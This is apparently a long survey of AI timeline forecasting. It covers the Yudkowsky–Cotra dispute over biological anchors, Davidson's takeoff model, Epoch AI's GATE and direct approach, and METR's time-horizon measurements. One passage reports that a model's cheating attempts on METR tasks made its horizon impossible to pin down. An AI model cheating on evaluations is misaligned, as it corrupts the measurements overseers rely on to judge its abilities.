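A harder problem for Yudkowsky is that in 1988 his rule would have wrongly implied that Moravec's brain estimate was too high and that AGI would arrive before Moravec's hardware date. Yudkowsky raises this objection himself, in words he imagines Open Philanthropy saying, and says he does not give it "zero weight". He also admits making the mistake himself. As a young man he hoped to build AGI before Moravec's date, and he once spray-painted "Singularity 2005" on a T-shirt.

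Only some estimates of the compute needed for AGI are upper bounds. If people already know a method that would produce AGI with a certain amount of compute, they can either use it or find one that needs less, so that amount is an upper bound. Moravec's 10¹³ was the speed of a machine that nobody knew how to program, so it could easily be too low for what people could actually build. Cotra meant her figures to describe a method that people more or less had, so they are upper bounds only if that method works.

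### The challenge to match new systems with old methods

Yudkowsky proposed a test of Cotra's steady halving. If better algorithms halve the cost of a task every two or three years, then older algorithms should be able to do the same task with modestly more compute. He worked out what this would mean for two well-known systems:

- Using only techniques from before the Transformer, which appeared in 2017, researchers should be able to match OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 with about twice the compute.
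- Using only the techniques of 2006, they should be able to match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, with 8 to 16 times the compute.

He plainly thought that they couldn't.

Cotra replied in the comments that she meant something different by the compute requirement. She defines it as the compute a good team would buy if it had two to five years to solve a task and as much money as it wanted. On that definition, she thought a good team could have matched GPT-2 a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, though she was unsure of the ratios. This definition is consistent, but it lets the team invent new methods during the project. The estimate for a given year therefore includes discoveries that nobody has made yet, and nobody can check it by running old programs on new machines.

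Another reader, the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy, asked whether any amount of compute would make a 1960s-style chatbot competitive with GPT-3. Mark Xu replied that each algorithm has a range in which extra compute helps, and gains very little beyond it. He argued that a newer algorithm is only somewhat better within an older one's range. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving with more compute after the older one has stopped.

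Paul Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with an engine from about two decades later. With the modern program, a team could have won in 1995 using about 50 times less compute than the winner used. With modern hardware, it could have won while spending more than 1,000 times less money on computing. By this measure, hardware mattered much more than software. The software gain amounts to halving the compute needed about every three and a half years, which is close to Cotra's slower rates. But Christiano added that the answer reverses if the goal is to play at the level of 2015, because the old programs basically cannot reach that level on any amount of hardware.

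The objection is strongest against Cotra's assumption that the compute needed for AGI halves at a steady rate. That rate came mainly from image classifiers, and it measures how quickly the compute needed to match older methods falls. No method has reached AGI, so a new idea can reduce the compute needed by far more, or existing methods may never reach it. A steady halving is therefore a guess about how a series of such jumps will average out.

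### Platt's law and Moravec's record

The science fiction writer Charles Platt observed that forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years away. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge mentioned this observation in a 1993 speech that predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". But he also gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Cotra's median of 2052 was 32 years away when she published it. Yudkowsky suggested that her model had enough adjustable inputs to produce the number that sounds reasonable to people.

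The law fits only loosely. Kurzweil's date of 2029 was 24 years away when he published his 2005 book. In 1991 Moravec expected robots with most human abilities in 39 to 49 years, and in 2009 Legg thought AGI was most likely 16 years away. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, drew Platt's line through a collection of past forecasts and thought it fitted well enough for a half-joking law. Karnofsky disagreed. When Barnett then fitted a trend line, it did not match the law well and predicted waits of more than 30 years. He got a better fit, and a median wait of 25 years, by dropping every forecast later than 2100, a step he called very arbitrary.

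Karnofsky added that readers of the report do not all arrive at the same date. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew people who had read the same analysis and arrived at 15 years or less. This weakens the claim that the model automatically produces an estimate of 30 years, but it also shows how much the result depends on the reader's judgement.

Karnofsky went further and argued that similarity to Moravec's forecast does not discredit a newer one. He accepted Yudkowsky's reading that *Mind Children* predicted AGI for about 2010, or 2010 to 2020 with a margin for error. In 1988 most people would have said that human-level AI was nowhere in sight. If transformative AI comes around 2060, as Karnofsky then expected, Moravec was much closer than they were. If it comes between 2025 and 2040, which Karnofsky understood to be roughly Yudkowsky's view, Moravec did extremely well.

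Christiano and others said that Yudkowsky had misread Moravec's book, which puts human-level machines about 40 years after 1988. Christiano also objected to Yudkowsky's claim that this forecasting method never works, writing that anyone who says a method fails should compare it with another. He thought Moravec's view held up better than the view Yudkowsky held ten years later. In 1999 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, gave 2020 as the most realistic date for AI that improves itself to superhuman levels.

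Moravec's forecast compares well with these alternatives, but that is weak support for his method. Someone who applied Platt's law in 1988, without considering brains or computers, would have predicted 2018, which is also between 2010 and 2020.

### What a soft upper bound requires

Karnofsky's main reply is that Yudkowsky attacked a claim Cotra didn't make, that AGI's builders would train one enormous model in the way she described. She argued that by the time that route is affordable, somebody will plausibly have taken it or a cheaper one. That argument alone would make her date a soft upper bound. But she also saw reasons AGI might arrive later, and after weighing both, she treated her result as a rough central estimate.

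In his essay on bounding timelines, Karnofsky agreed with much of the criticism. He expected transformative AI to grow out of many narrower systems, with better designs and more data at every stage, rather than a single giant training run. He also accepted that the model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, so it cannot identify the most likely year. He instead used it to decide which probabilities were hard to defend.

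| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take a massive amount of computation to attempt even once. Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if nobody had built transformative AI by then. He would normally take that to mean a 60–65% chance that someone will have built it, but he lowered the figure to 50% because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof.

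The date works as a soft upper bound only if the brute-force route succeeds with roughly the compute Cotra estimated and developers have everything else it needs, such as training data. Prices and budgets must also develop roughly as she projected. If all this holds, discovering a better method can only bring the date forward.

Yudkowsky denied that the brute-force route would succeed. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain, with the training methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He argued that neither Moravec nor Cotra could be sure what a given amount of compute would produce. Karnofsky didn't think the exact GPT design would be enough, but he thought something fairly close to it was a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it. He said this was the real disagreement and that Yudkowsky had spent little of his essay on it.

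A commenter who had worked on tests for language models questioned whether the training data would exist. GPT-3 could learn from the enormous amount of text that people had already written, but for many other abilities nobody knew what the right data would look like, let alone how to collect it. Karnofsky found this objection stronger than the points Yudkowsky had concentrated on. He answered that if compute became plentiful and data became the obstacle, people would shift money and effort to data, and that several decades would give them a long time to solve the problem.

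Karnofsky also uses the model for more than an upper bound. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%, partly because training on long tasks would still cost too much by then. That is a claim about how early AI can arrive, which an upper bound cannot support. The claim assumes that nobody finds a much cheaper method in the meantime, and Karnofsky defended this assumption only by saying that he saw no particular reason to expect one within 15 years. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest here, because if the requirement can drop suddenly, the current cost of training on long tasks doesn't rule out an early date. Karnofsky partly conceded this when he wrote that people with short timelines for reasons unrelated to biology need not change their minds because of the report.

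### "Uninformative" and "too late"

Yudkowsky wanted to say that Cotra's estimate of when AGI will arrive is both uninformative and too late. Near the end of the dialogue, Open Philanthropy points out that these claims are hard to combine. If brute force would work and researchers will predictably find a method that needs less compute, her estimate is too late, but it is also a useful upper bound. If brute force might not work, AGI could easily take longer than she thought, so nobody can say that her estimate is predictably too late.

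Yudkowsky grants that "there's some justice to that". He now says that one can learn very little from the estimate itself about when AGI will arrive, and that he thinks Cotra's timelines are too long because of his own view of AI. This removes the contradiction but leaves the second claim with much less support. His arguments about the brain no longer count towards it, and he declines to state a probability distribution or a median year, saying only that he seems to behave as if the median were well before 2050. As Alexander noted, Yudkowsky had also taken on a harder case than earlier forecasting failures could support, because Moravec's error was to expect AI too early, while Yudkowsky argues that Cotra expects it too late.

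He does have a good answer to people who say that anyone unsure about AGI should move towards Cotra's forecast because it is more spread out. Being unsure is not in itself a reason to choose a later date. A forecast with a median 50,000 years from now is even more spread out, but it implies about 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next 1,000 years, which is not a modest claim.

Yudkowsky recommends plans that would work with two years' warning or less, instead of giving a date. He points out that some people still thought nuclear weapons and the aeroplane were fifty years away two years before they appeared.

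### How his side remarks turned out

Yudkowsky's guess about scaling did badly. Before GPT-4 existed, he expected a brain-sized GPT to behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was far more capable than GPT-3, and later models built on the same basic design have gone far beyond GPT-4. However, he was talking about the exact GPT architecture and the training methods of 2021. Developers have since changed both, adding much more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and letting models compute for longer before they answer. But the upper bound only needed something fairly close to that architecture to keep improving, as Karnofsky had expected, and so far it has.

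Yudkowsky was also wrong about mixture-of-experts models, though in a way that helps his main argument. These networks have many parts but use only a few of them on any given input, so a model can be very large without using all its parameters at every step. Yudkowsky did not expect the technique to succeed, but developers have since adopted it widely. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each piece of text. Yudkowsky had mentioned the technique as the kind of fairly small change that would upset Cotra's calculations if it more than halved computing costs every two years. Most later estimates of overall algorithmic progress are faster than that.

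### Whether knowledge follows compute

Carl Shulman, in the most popular comment on Yudkowsky's essay, argued that knowledge is less separate from compute than the three-factor argument assumes. Researchers with more compute can run more experiments and use methods that would be hopeless on smaller machines. Over the history of AI, compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Shulman thought, based on the evidence, that hardware had contributed more to progress than software, especially if one counts the software that better hardware made possible. A forecaster should therefore consider compute, labour and time together, and give compute the most attention.

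Kosoy objected that a steady number of researchers does not mean a steady level of knowledge, because each year's work adds to what people knew before. If Xu's account of algorithms were right, she argued, researchers would always find a good algorithm soon after they had the compute to use it, and ideas would rarely be the bottleneck. A brain-based estimate would then be a reasonable upper bound, as long as the brain's algorithm is of a kind that researchers can find. But she found it suspicious that performance should rise smoothly with compute across very different algorithms.

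Yudkowsky has his imaginary Moravec argue more simply that evolution is stupid, so engineers with as much computation as evolution needed should soon work out how to arrange it. Yudkowsky answers that if this were true, supercomputers should already be better at matching the vision and agility of spiders. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects researchers to have the ideas as soon as they have the hardware, but it is less effective against Shulman, who claims only that hardware has been the larger influence.

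The objection therefore succeeds against the crossing argument. Forecasters cannot get a date for AGI from an estimate of the brain's computation unless they also estimate how much compute people will need given what they know, and they cannot get that second estimate from the brain. But Yudkowsky did not show that growth in compute is uninformative. If Shulman is right, forecasters can leave the brain out and still learn a good deal from how AI has improved as compute has grown. How much they can learn depends on how quickly and steadily the compute requirement falls, which researchers can at least try to measure.

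## Models of compute, algorithms and automated research

Cotra assumed that chips and algorithms would keep improving at rates she fixed in advance. But AI may be able to do part of AI research well before it can do everything, and it would then speed up progress in both chips and algorithms. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built this feedback into a new model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He mainly wanted to estimate the length of takeoff, which he defines as the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The model's median date for AGI is about 2043.

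### What Davidson took from the brain

Davidson defines AGI as AI that can readily do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His full *Takeoff speeds report* counts the thinking in physical jobs as cognitive tasks, such as a plumber's choice of how to fix a leak. AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would profit from adapting their work to use the AI and could do so within a year. The report weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020.

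His median estimate is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ FLOP. This estimate still depends on the biological anchors, because he derived it from Cotra's distribution for TAI. He raised that distribution by a factor of ten because AGI is harder, and cut from 10% to 4% the chance that training takes more compute than evolution used.

Davidson also needed an estimate of the compute AGI takes to run, and used 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, Cotra's central figure for a model on the scale of the brain. His dates depend much less on this number. A training run of 10³⁶ FLOP that lasts four months needs computers that do about 10²⁹ FLOP/s, and afterwards those computers could run ten trillion copies. If each copy took a thousand times more compute, they could still run ten billion.

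### How the loop works

In Davidson's model, spending, chips and algorithms together determine the effective compute of the largest training run, and a cycle repeats:

1. Developers train a larger model, and its effective compute determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can do.
2. AI takes over those tasks in chip research, algorithm research and the wider economy, and people move to the tasks that remain.
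3. Chips and algorithms improve faster, and a richer economy has more to spend on computers.
4. The next training run therefore has more effective compute, and AI takes over more tasks.

Davidson also models growth in human effort. He assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. After that, research spending grows faster, and the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. He estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research leads to about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Each doubling of cumulative spending on algorithm research makes algorithms only about 2.4 times as efficient.

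Suppose AI can do half the tasks in a research project. People can then spend all their time on the other half, which doubles output even if AI only matches what people did before. Running far more AIs raises output further, but the tasks left to people limit the gain. Unlimited AI labour on half the tasks raises output eightfold, under Davidson's best guess about how well one kind of work can replace another. In general, if AI does a fraction x of the tasks, output rises by a factor of between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³.

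The full model adds other bottlenecks. Researchers need equipment to test chips and computers to test algorithms, and thinking cannot fully replace either.

### The gap between 20% and 100%

The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks than AI that can readily do the easiest 20%. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. His evidence is indirect:

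- GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude.
- People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher on average. Stretched to a brain ten times as large, this gives 120 points, which suggests a gap of only about two orders of magnitude.
- Companies find it hard to hand over part of a job without reorganising the rest. AI that is useful for partial automation may therefore be nearly good enough for full automation, which also suggests a small gap.
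- If the easiest tasks need only short-horizon training and the hardest need long-horizon training, in Cotra's sense, the gap exceeds five orders of magnitude.

An example shows how the loop brings AGI forward. Suppose AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap is four orders of magnitude, and people alone would raise effective compute by half an order of magnitude a year, which is Davidson's rough average. Suppose also that x, the share of tasks AI can do, rises evenly across the gap, and that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1/(1 − x), the lower of the two figures above.

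| Effective compute | Tasks automated at the start of the stage | Speed-up | Years without the loop | Years with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³² to 10³³ | 20% | 1.25x | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10³³ to 10³⁴ | 40% | 1.67x | 2 | 1.2 |
| 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 60% | 2.5x | 2 | 0.8 |
| 10³⁵ to 10³⁶ | 80% | 5x | 2 | 0.4 |
| Whole gap | | | 8 | 4 |

If AI reaches the 20% mark in 2036, AGI arrives in 2040 instead of 2044. In Davidson's own simulation, which has more frictions and more ways for AI to help, the time falls from about 12 years to 5.

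A narrower gap makes takeoff faster but can delay AGI. If the requirement stays at 10³⁶ FLOP but the gap is only two orders of magnitude, AI reaches the 20% mark at 10³⁴ FLOP, in 2040, and needs two more years to cross the gap. AGI arrives in 2042, two years later than with the wider gap, because AI started helping later.

### The 2043 median and its critics

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different values for each input. *Monte Carlo analysis* reports a 10% chance that AI capable of automating all cognitive tasks arrives before 2030, rising to 50% by 2043, 80% by 2070 and 89% by 2100. The median is ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for Cotra's model, and takeoff lasts about three years in the median simulation. When he lowered the median requirement to 10³¹ FLOP, the median date moved to 2033.

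Davidson lists several limitations of the model, including that it omits training data and assumes that companies put AI to work without delay. It also treats every advance in algorithms as a reduction in the compute required, so AGI has to come from improving the methods of 2020. Yudkowsky had attacked this assumption in Cotra's report, and Davidson does not defend it at length. He gives only about a 6% probability to a large, sudden jump in AI progress around the human level.

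A critic who examined the model's code found that it also uses the gap between the compute needed to automate 20% and 100% of tasks to calculate the compute needed for easier tasks. Suppose a forecaster decides that AGI needs a thousand times more compute than she thought, but leaves her estimate for the 20% mark alone. The model then lowers the compute needed to automate 5% of tasks by a factor of about 12. Investors start increasing their spending roughly two and a half years earlier, even though she only became more pessimistic about the hardest tasks. This effect disappeared when the critic changed the code so that the compute needed for easy tasks no longer depended on the compute needed for hard ones.

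The same critic disputed Davidson's claim that, for a given requirement, a slower takeoff means an earlier AGI. The claim holds in the model when only the gap changes, but in reality, whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate might also limit how much AI can help with research. Widening the gap, strengthening the bottlenecks and preventing extra running compute from making up for a smaller training run can make takeoff slower and AGI later. The objection is sound, so Davidson's rule applies only if the causes of a slow takeoff leave research largely unaffected.

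Reviewers disagreed on whether 2043 was too early or too late. Kannegieter presented Davidson with five arguments for later dates. Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about three million times lower than Davidson's median, along with a smaller gap and faster gains from algorithm research. The wake-up date, which has a median of 2036 in the simulations, looks too late because AI spending surged well before then. A 2025 rerun of the model used newer inputs.

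### GATE and the wider economy

Davidson chose by hand how fast investment would grow before and after the wake-up, assumptions he called "hacky". Epoch AI's *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates investment from its expected returns. In the model, a planner runs the world economy to give people as much consumption as possible over time. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, computers, chip research and algorithm research, and divides the computers between training AI and running it. If automation will raise output enough, the planner cuts current consumption to build more computers. Building them too quickly wastes money, partly because a new chip factory takes about two years to complete.

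In GATE, the share of tasks AI can do depends on effective compute. By default, the share is 10% until effective compute reaches about 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP. It then rises by 15 percentage points with each order of magnitude, reaching 100% at 10³⁶·⁵.

The requirement of 10³⁶·⁵ again comes from Cotra. GATE also uses the brain to estimate the compute needed to run AI. For the hardest tasks, Erdil and colleagues start from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and multiply it by 10 to 100, because they consider the brain very efficient.

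GATE's estimate of the point at which automation starts to rise is partly circular. Erdil and colleagues admit that they have only weak evidence for it. They cite forecasts, including Davidson's, that AI could automate a substantial amount of work within a decade, and calculate how much compute the largest training run would use by then. If those forecasts are wrong by ten years, this estimate is wrong too, so GATE cannot provide independent support for them.

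GATE is better at showing how economic conditions change the path to automation. For example, investors may hold back because they don't know how much compute is needed for automation, or companies may spend too little on research because competitors can copy the results. Users can add both effects and choose the settings, so GATE produces scenarios rather than a single forecast.

One of GATE's stated limitations may be a serious problem for its compute requirement. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. By default, GATE lets algorithms become at most 10,000 times more efficient, so reaching 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP takes at least 3 × 10³² physical FLOP, which is above that whole range. If both the minimum and the range are right, AGI has to come from a method that needs less compute or a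 new way of training, and GATE represents neither.

### The direct approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a "direct approach" to estimating the compute needed for AGI without comparisons to the brain. It starts from scaling laws, which are empirical formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as training compute grows.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Some error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write. The rest, called excess error, reflects how much the model's writing differs from human writing. A judge who reads a passage gets a little evidence from each word about whether a person wrote it. When the excess error is smaller, each word gives less evidence, so the judge needs a longer passage to decide.

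In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett defines k as the length of text over which a trained judge cannot tell a model's output from human writing. The forecaster chooses a k long enough for transformative work, such as the length of a scientific paper, calculates how small the model's excess error must be to reach it, and uses the scaling law to find the training compute required.

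The result is very sensitive to both choices. Making k ten times longer requires the excess error to be roughly ten times smaller. If excess error halves each time compute grows a hundredfold, reducing it tenfold takes 3.3 halvings, which multiplies compute by more than four million. If it halves with every thirtyfold increase, the factor is only about 80,000. Forecasters also have to assume that the scaling law holds over many more orders of magnitude than anyone has tested.

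Barnett presents the result as an upper bound because a model can be better than people at a task without imitating them, and developers can train it in ways that use less compute. Critics pointed out that imitation is an inefficient way to produce a capable system. Another objection is that the "unavoidable" error in a scaling law is specific to one kind of model and one body of data, so a model with no error beyond that might still not write like a human. If so, the calculation might not even give an upper bound. Text also leaves out much of the work behind it, so a model could write a convincing scientific paper without being able to do the experiments it describes.

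Epoch AI combined this requirement with forecasts of investment, chip prices and algorithmic progress to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. It described the result as an illustration of what a well-informed extrapolation might predict. The method replaces the biological anchors with something researchers can partly measure, but someone still has to decide how long a convincing text an AI must be able to write to count as transformative.

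### Twelve more orders of magnitude

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) asked readers to imagine that all computers suddenly became a trillion times faster in 2016. DeepMind's StarCraft player and GPT-3 would then each have used 10³⁵ FLOP in training instead of 10²³. Rather than estimate how much compute transformative AI would require, he described some systems that people might have built over the next five years and asked how likely it was that at least one would be transformative.

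He thought this was a practical way to ask the main question behind disagreements over timelines: "Can we get TAI just by throwing more compute at the problem?" In a poll of his readers, almost no one put the probability below 80%, though he later met several people who did.

If an answer of 80% is spread evenly over the twelve orders of magnitude, each one gets a probability of almost 7%. The chance of TAI then reaches 40% within six years if effective compute grows tenfold a year.

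But the even spread is an extra assumption. One critic objected that Kokotajlo's examples all use about twelve extra orders of magnitude of compute, so they give no reason to think that three or four would be enough. Kokotajlo replied that anyone who becomes convinced that TAI is unlikely to need more than twelve should move the probability they had given to larger amounts to all the smaller ones. This is correct, but how much goes to each depends on what the person believed beforehand, so someone who thought eleven or twelve far more likely than three will still think so.

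Another reader complained that a trillion sounds impressive but doesn't show what a system could do. Kokotajlo agreed that the number meant little by itself. He had written the examples to make it concrete, and said that the real argument was to look at how existing systems improved with scale and imagine that improvement continuing.

Kokotajlo's scenario does not rely on a comparison with the brain, but the 10³⁵ FLOP it assumes is close to the median of Cotra's distribution. She gave that amount roughly even odds of being enough, while most of his readers gave it at least 80%. Neither she nor his readers had a system of that size to test.

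### Trying to locate the threshold

Davidson's model and GATE both require as an input the level of effective compute at which AI can do everything, which nobody has observed. It is also hard to tell how close current systems are to that level. Davidson measures compute in 2020 FLOP, so placing today's systems on his scale means multiplying the compute of the largest training run by all the algorithmic progress since 2020. The table shows this calculation for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP after six years of progress.

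| Assumed algorithmic progress | Effective compute, in 2020 FLOP | Position on Davidson's best-guess scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x a year (Davidson) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Far below the 20% mark |
| 2x a year (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | 6 × 10²⁷ | Far below the 20% mark |
| 3x a year (Genewein and colleagues) | 7 × 10²⁸ | About three orders of magnitude below it |
| 10x a year (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10³² | At the 20% mark |
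| 50x a year (high end of Epoch AI's interval) | 2 × 10³⁶ | Past the requirement for AGI |

Epoch AI did not mean its interval to describe six years of constant progress, and either the progress or the requirement in the last row is plainly wrong. The more moderate rates still put today's AI anywhere from three orders of magnitude below the 20% mark to right at it. The results of the next tenfold increase will not resolve this uncertainty unless researchers can also measure progress in algorithms.

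The share of tasks is no easier to measure. Davidson says that most of his measures of takeoff are not straightforward to observe, at least today. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* considers a related problem, how a given increase in effective compute affects ability. Its median guess is that AI would add about six orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first year after it fully automated research at an AI company. Davidson's best guess is that four are enough to go from AI that can do the easiest fifth of tasks to AI that can do all of them, but nobody knows whether each order of magnitude will add as much ability at that level.

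Erdil and colleagues cite computer vision as one success for compute thresholds. At the usual pace of Moore's Law, the gap that Moravec found in 1976 between computers and the human visual cortex would close in about 40 years, and computer vision did become impressive by about 2016. This is some evidence that brain comparisons can work for a particular ability. However, Moravec expected the hardware much sooner, and Erdil and colleagues added the 40-year figure when they already knew how vision had turned out.

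### Where the uncertainty goes

Davidson's dates vary less with the requirement than Cotra's do. He compared the two models at three levels:

| FLOP to train AGI with 2020 algorithms | Effective FLOP gap | TAI in Cotra's model | AI could automate all cognitive work in Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 10³ | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 10⁴ | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 10⁶ | 2062 | 2050 |

A millionfold difference in the requirement moves Cotra's date by 19 years and Davidson's by 12. The loop explains part of the smaller shift in Davidson's date, since the last orders of magnitude pass quickly once AI does most of the research. Davidson also assumes a wider gap between the 20% mark and the full requirement when the requirement is higher. From the top row to the bottom, the requirement grows a millionfold, but the compute needed for the 20% mark grows only a thousandfold. Much of the uncertainty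 about AGI has therefore shifted to how early AI can do useful research and how much the remaining human tasks hold it back.

That is an improvement because researchers can study those questions before AGI exists. They can time AI systems on research tasks and check whether laboratories using these systems make faster progress. Such evidence could show that Davidson's loop has started, even if the compute needed to finish it remains unknown. The later AI Futures Model uses this approach, tying the automation of coding to measured abilities instead of comparisons with the brain.

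## Forecasting from measured abilities and expert judgement

Forecasters who do not know how much compute AGI needs can instead measure how fast AI systems' abilities are improving and extend the trend. The measure they use most is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

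### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long people take to complete its tasks. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. METR hires professionals in these fields with an average of about five years' experience. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, it paid them extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task.

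Each AI model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, so a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

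In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR corrects several misreadings of the time horizon. The horizon does not measure how long a model can work by itself, since AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour problems in a row still count as one-hour tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

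### The growth rate and a month-long horizon

OpenAI's GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about 50 minutes in early 2025. The horizon doubled more than ten times in six years, or about once every seven months.

The pace has since picked up. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* described this as growth of about 10x a year, up from 3.3x. It attributed the speedup to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because developers cannot keep increasing one part of the training budget so fast.

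METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks and showed no slowdown. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's findings that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

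This is faster than Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had expected. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of staying below about 40 hours, or one work week. Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

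Extending the trend from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 to one working month (167 hours) requires a 4.2-fold increase, or about 2.1 doublings. This would take a little over 7 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or 13 months at the long-run rate of 196 days per doubling. The table gives the same calculation for longer horizons, counting 2,000 working hours in a year.

| 50% horizon | Doublings from 40 hours | Date if each takes 3.6 months | Date if each takes 196 days |
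|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.1 | Mid-2027 | About the start of 2028 |
| One year | 5.6 | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| 100 years | 12.3 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2033 |

### Few long tasks, and which tasks

METR's measurements are weakest for long tasks, which is where forecasters need them. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, only 31 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. It estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 if METR excluded them and more than 270 if they counted as successes.

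The estimated growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis allowing for errors in the times humans took to complete the tasks. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. At the recent pace, a 2.3x error moves a forecast by only about four months. But ErnestScribbler could not rule out a bias that grows with task length. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would be wrong.

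A tenfold increase in the horizon may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly get harder for AI as they get longer for people. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models' horizons rose through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which may explain part of the faster growth after 2023. It cannot explain all of it, because the horizon also doubled every four months over the following 21 months, as it rose from about one hour to 40 hours.

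Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no scale of AI ability has equal units, so whether AI is "improving exponentially" depends on what one plots. A trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another, so forecasters who extend a straight line get different dates depending on the scale. The main argument for the time horizon is that its trend has held for seven years. This supports extending the trend for another year or two, but is weaker support for extending it through the twelve doublings to a horizon of 100 years.

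### Messy work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people share the graph as if it showed that AI is about to replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR itself rejects that reading. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Its human testers also come to each task without background knowledge. An employee who knows the project would often finish sooner, so an eight-hour horizon covers less than eight hours of that employee's work.

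AI developers now publish internal results, and these are much lower than the results on METR's tasks. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured its agents on real research work. The agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

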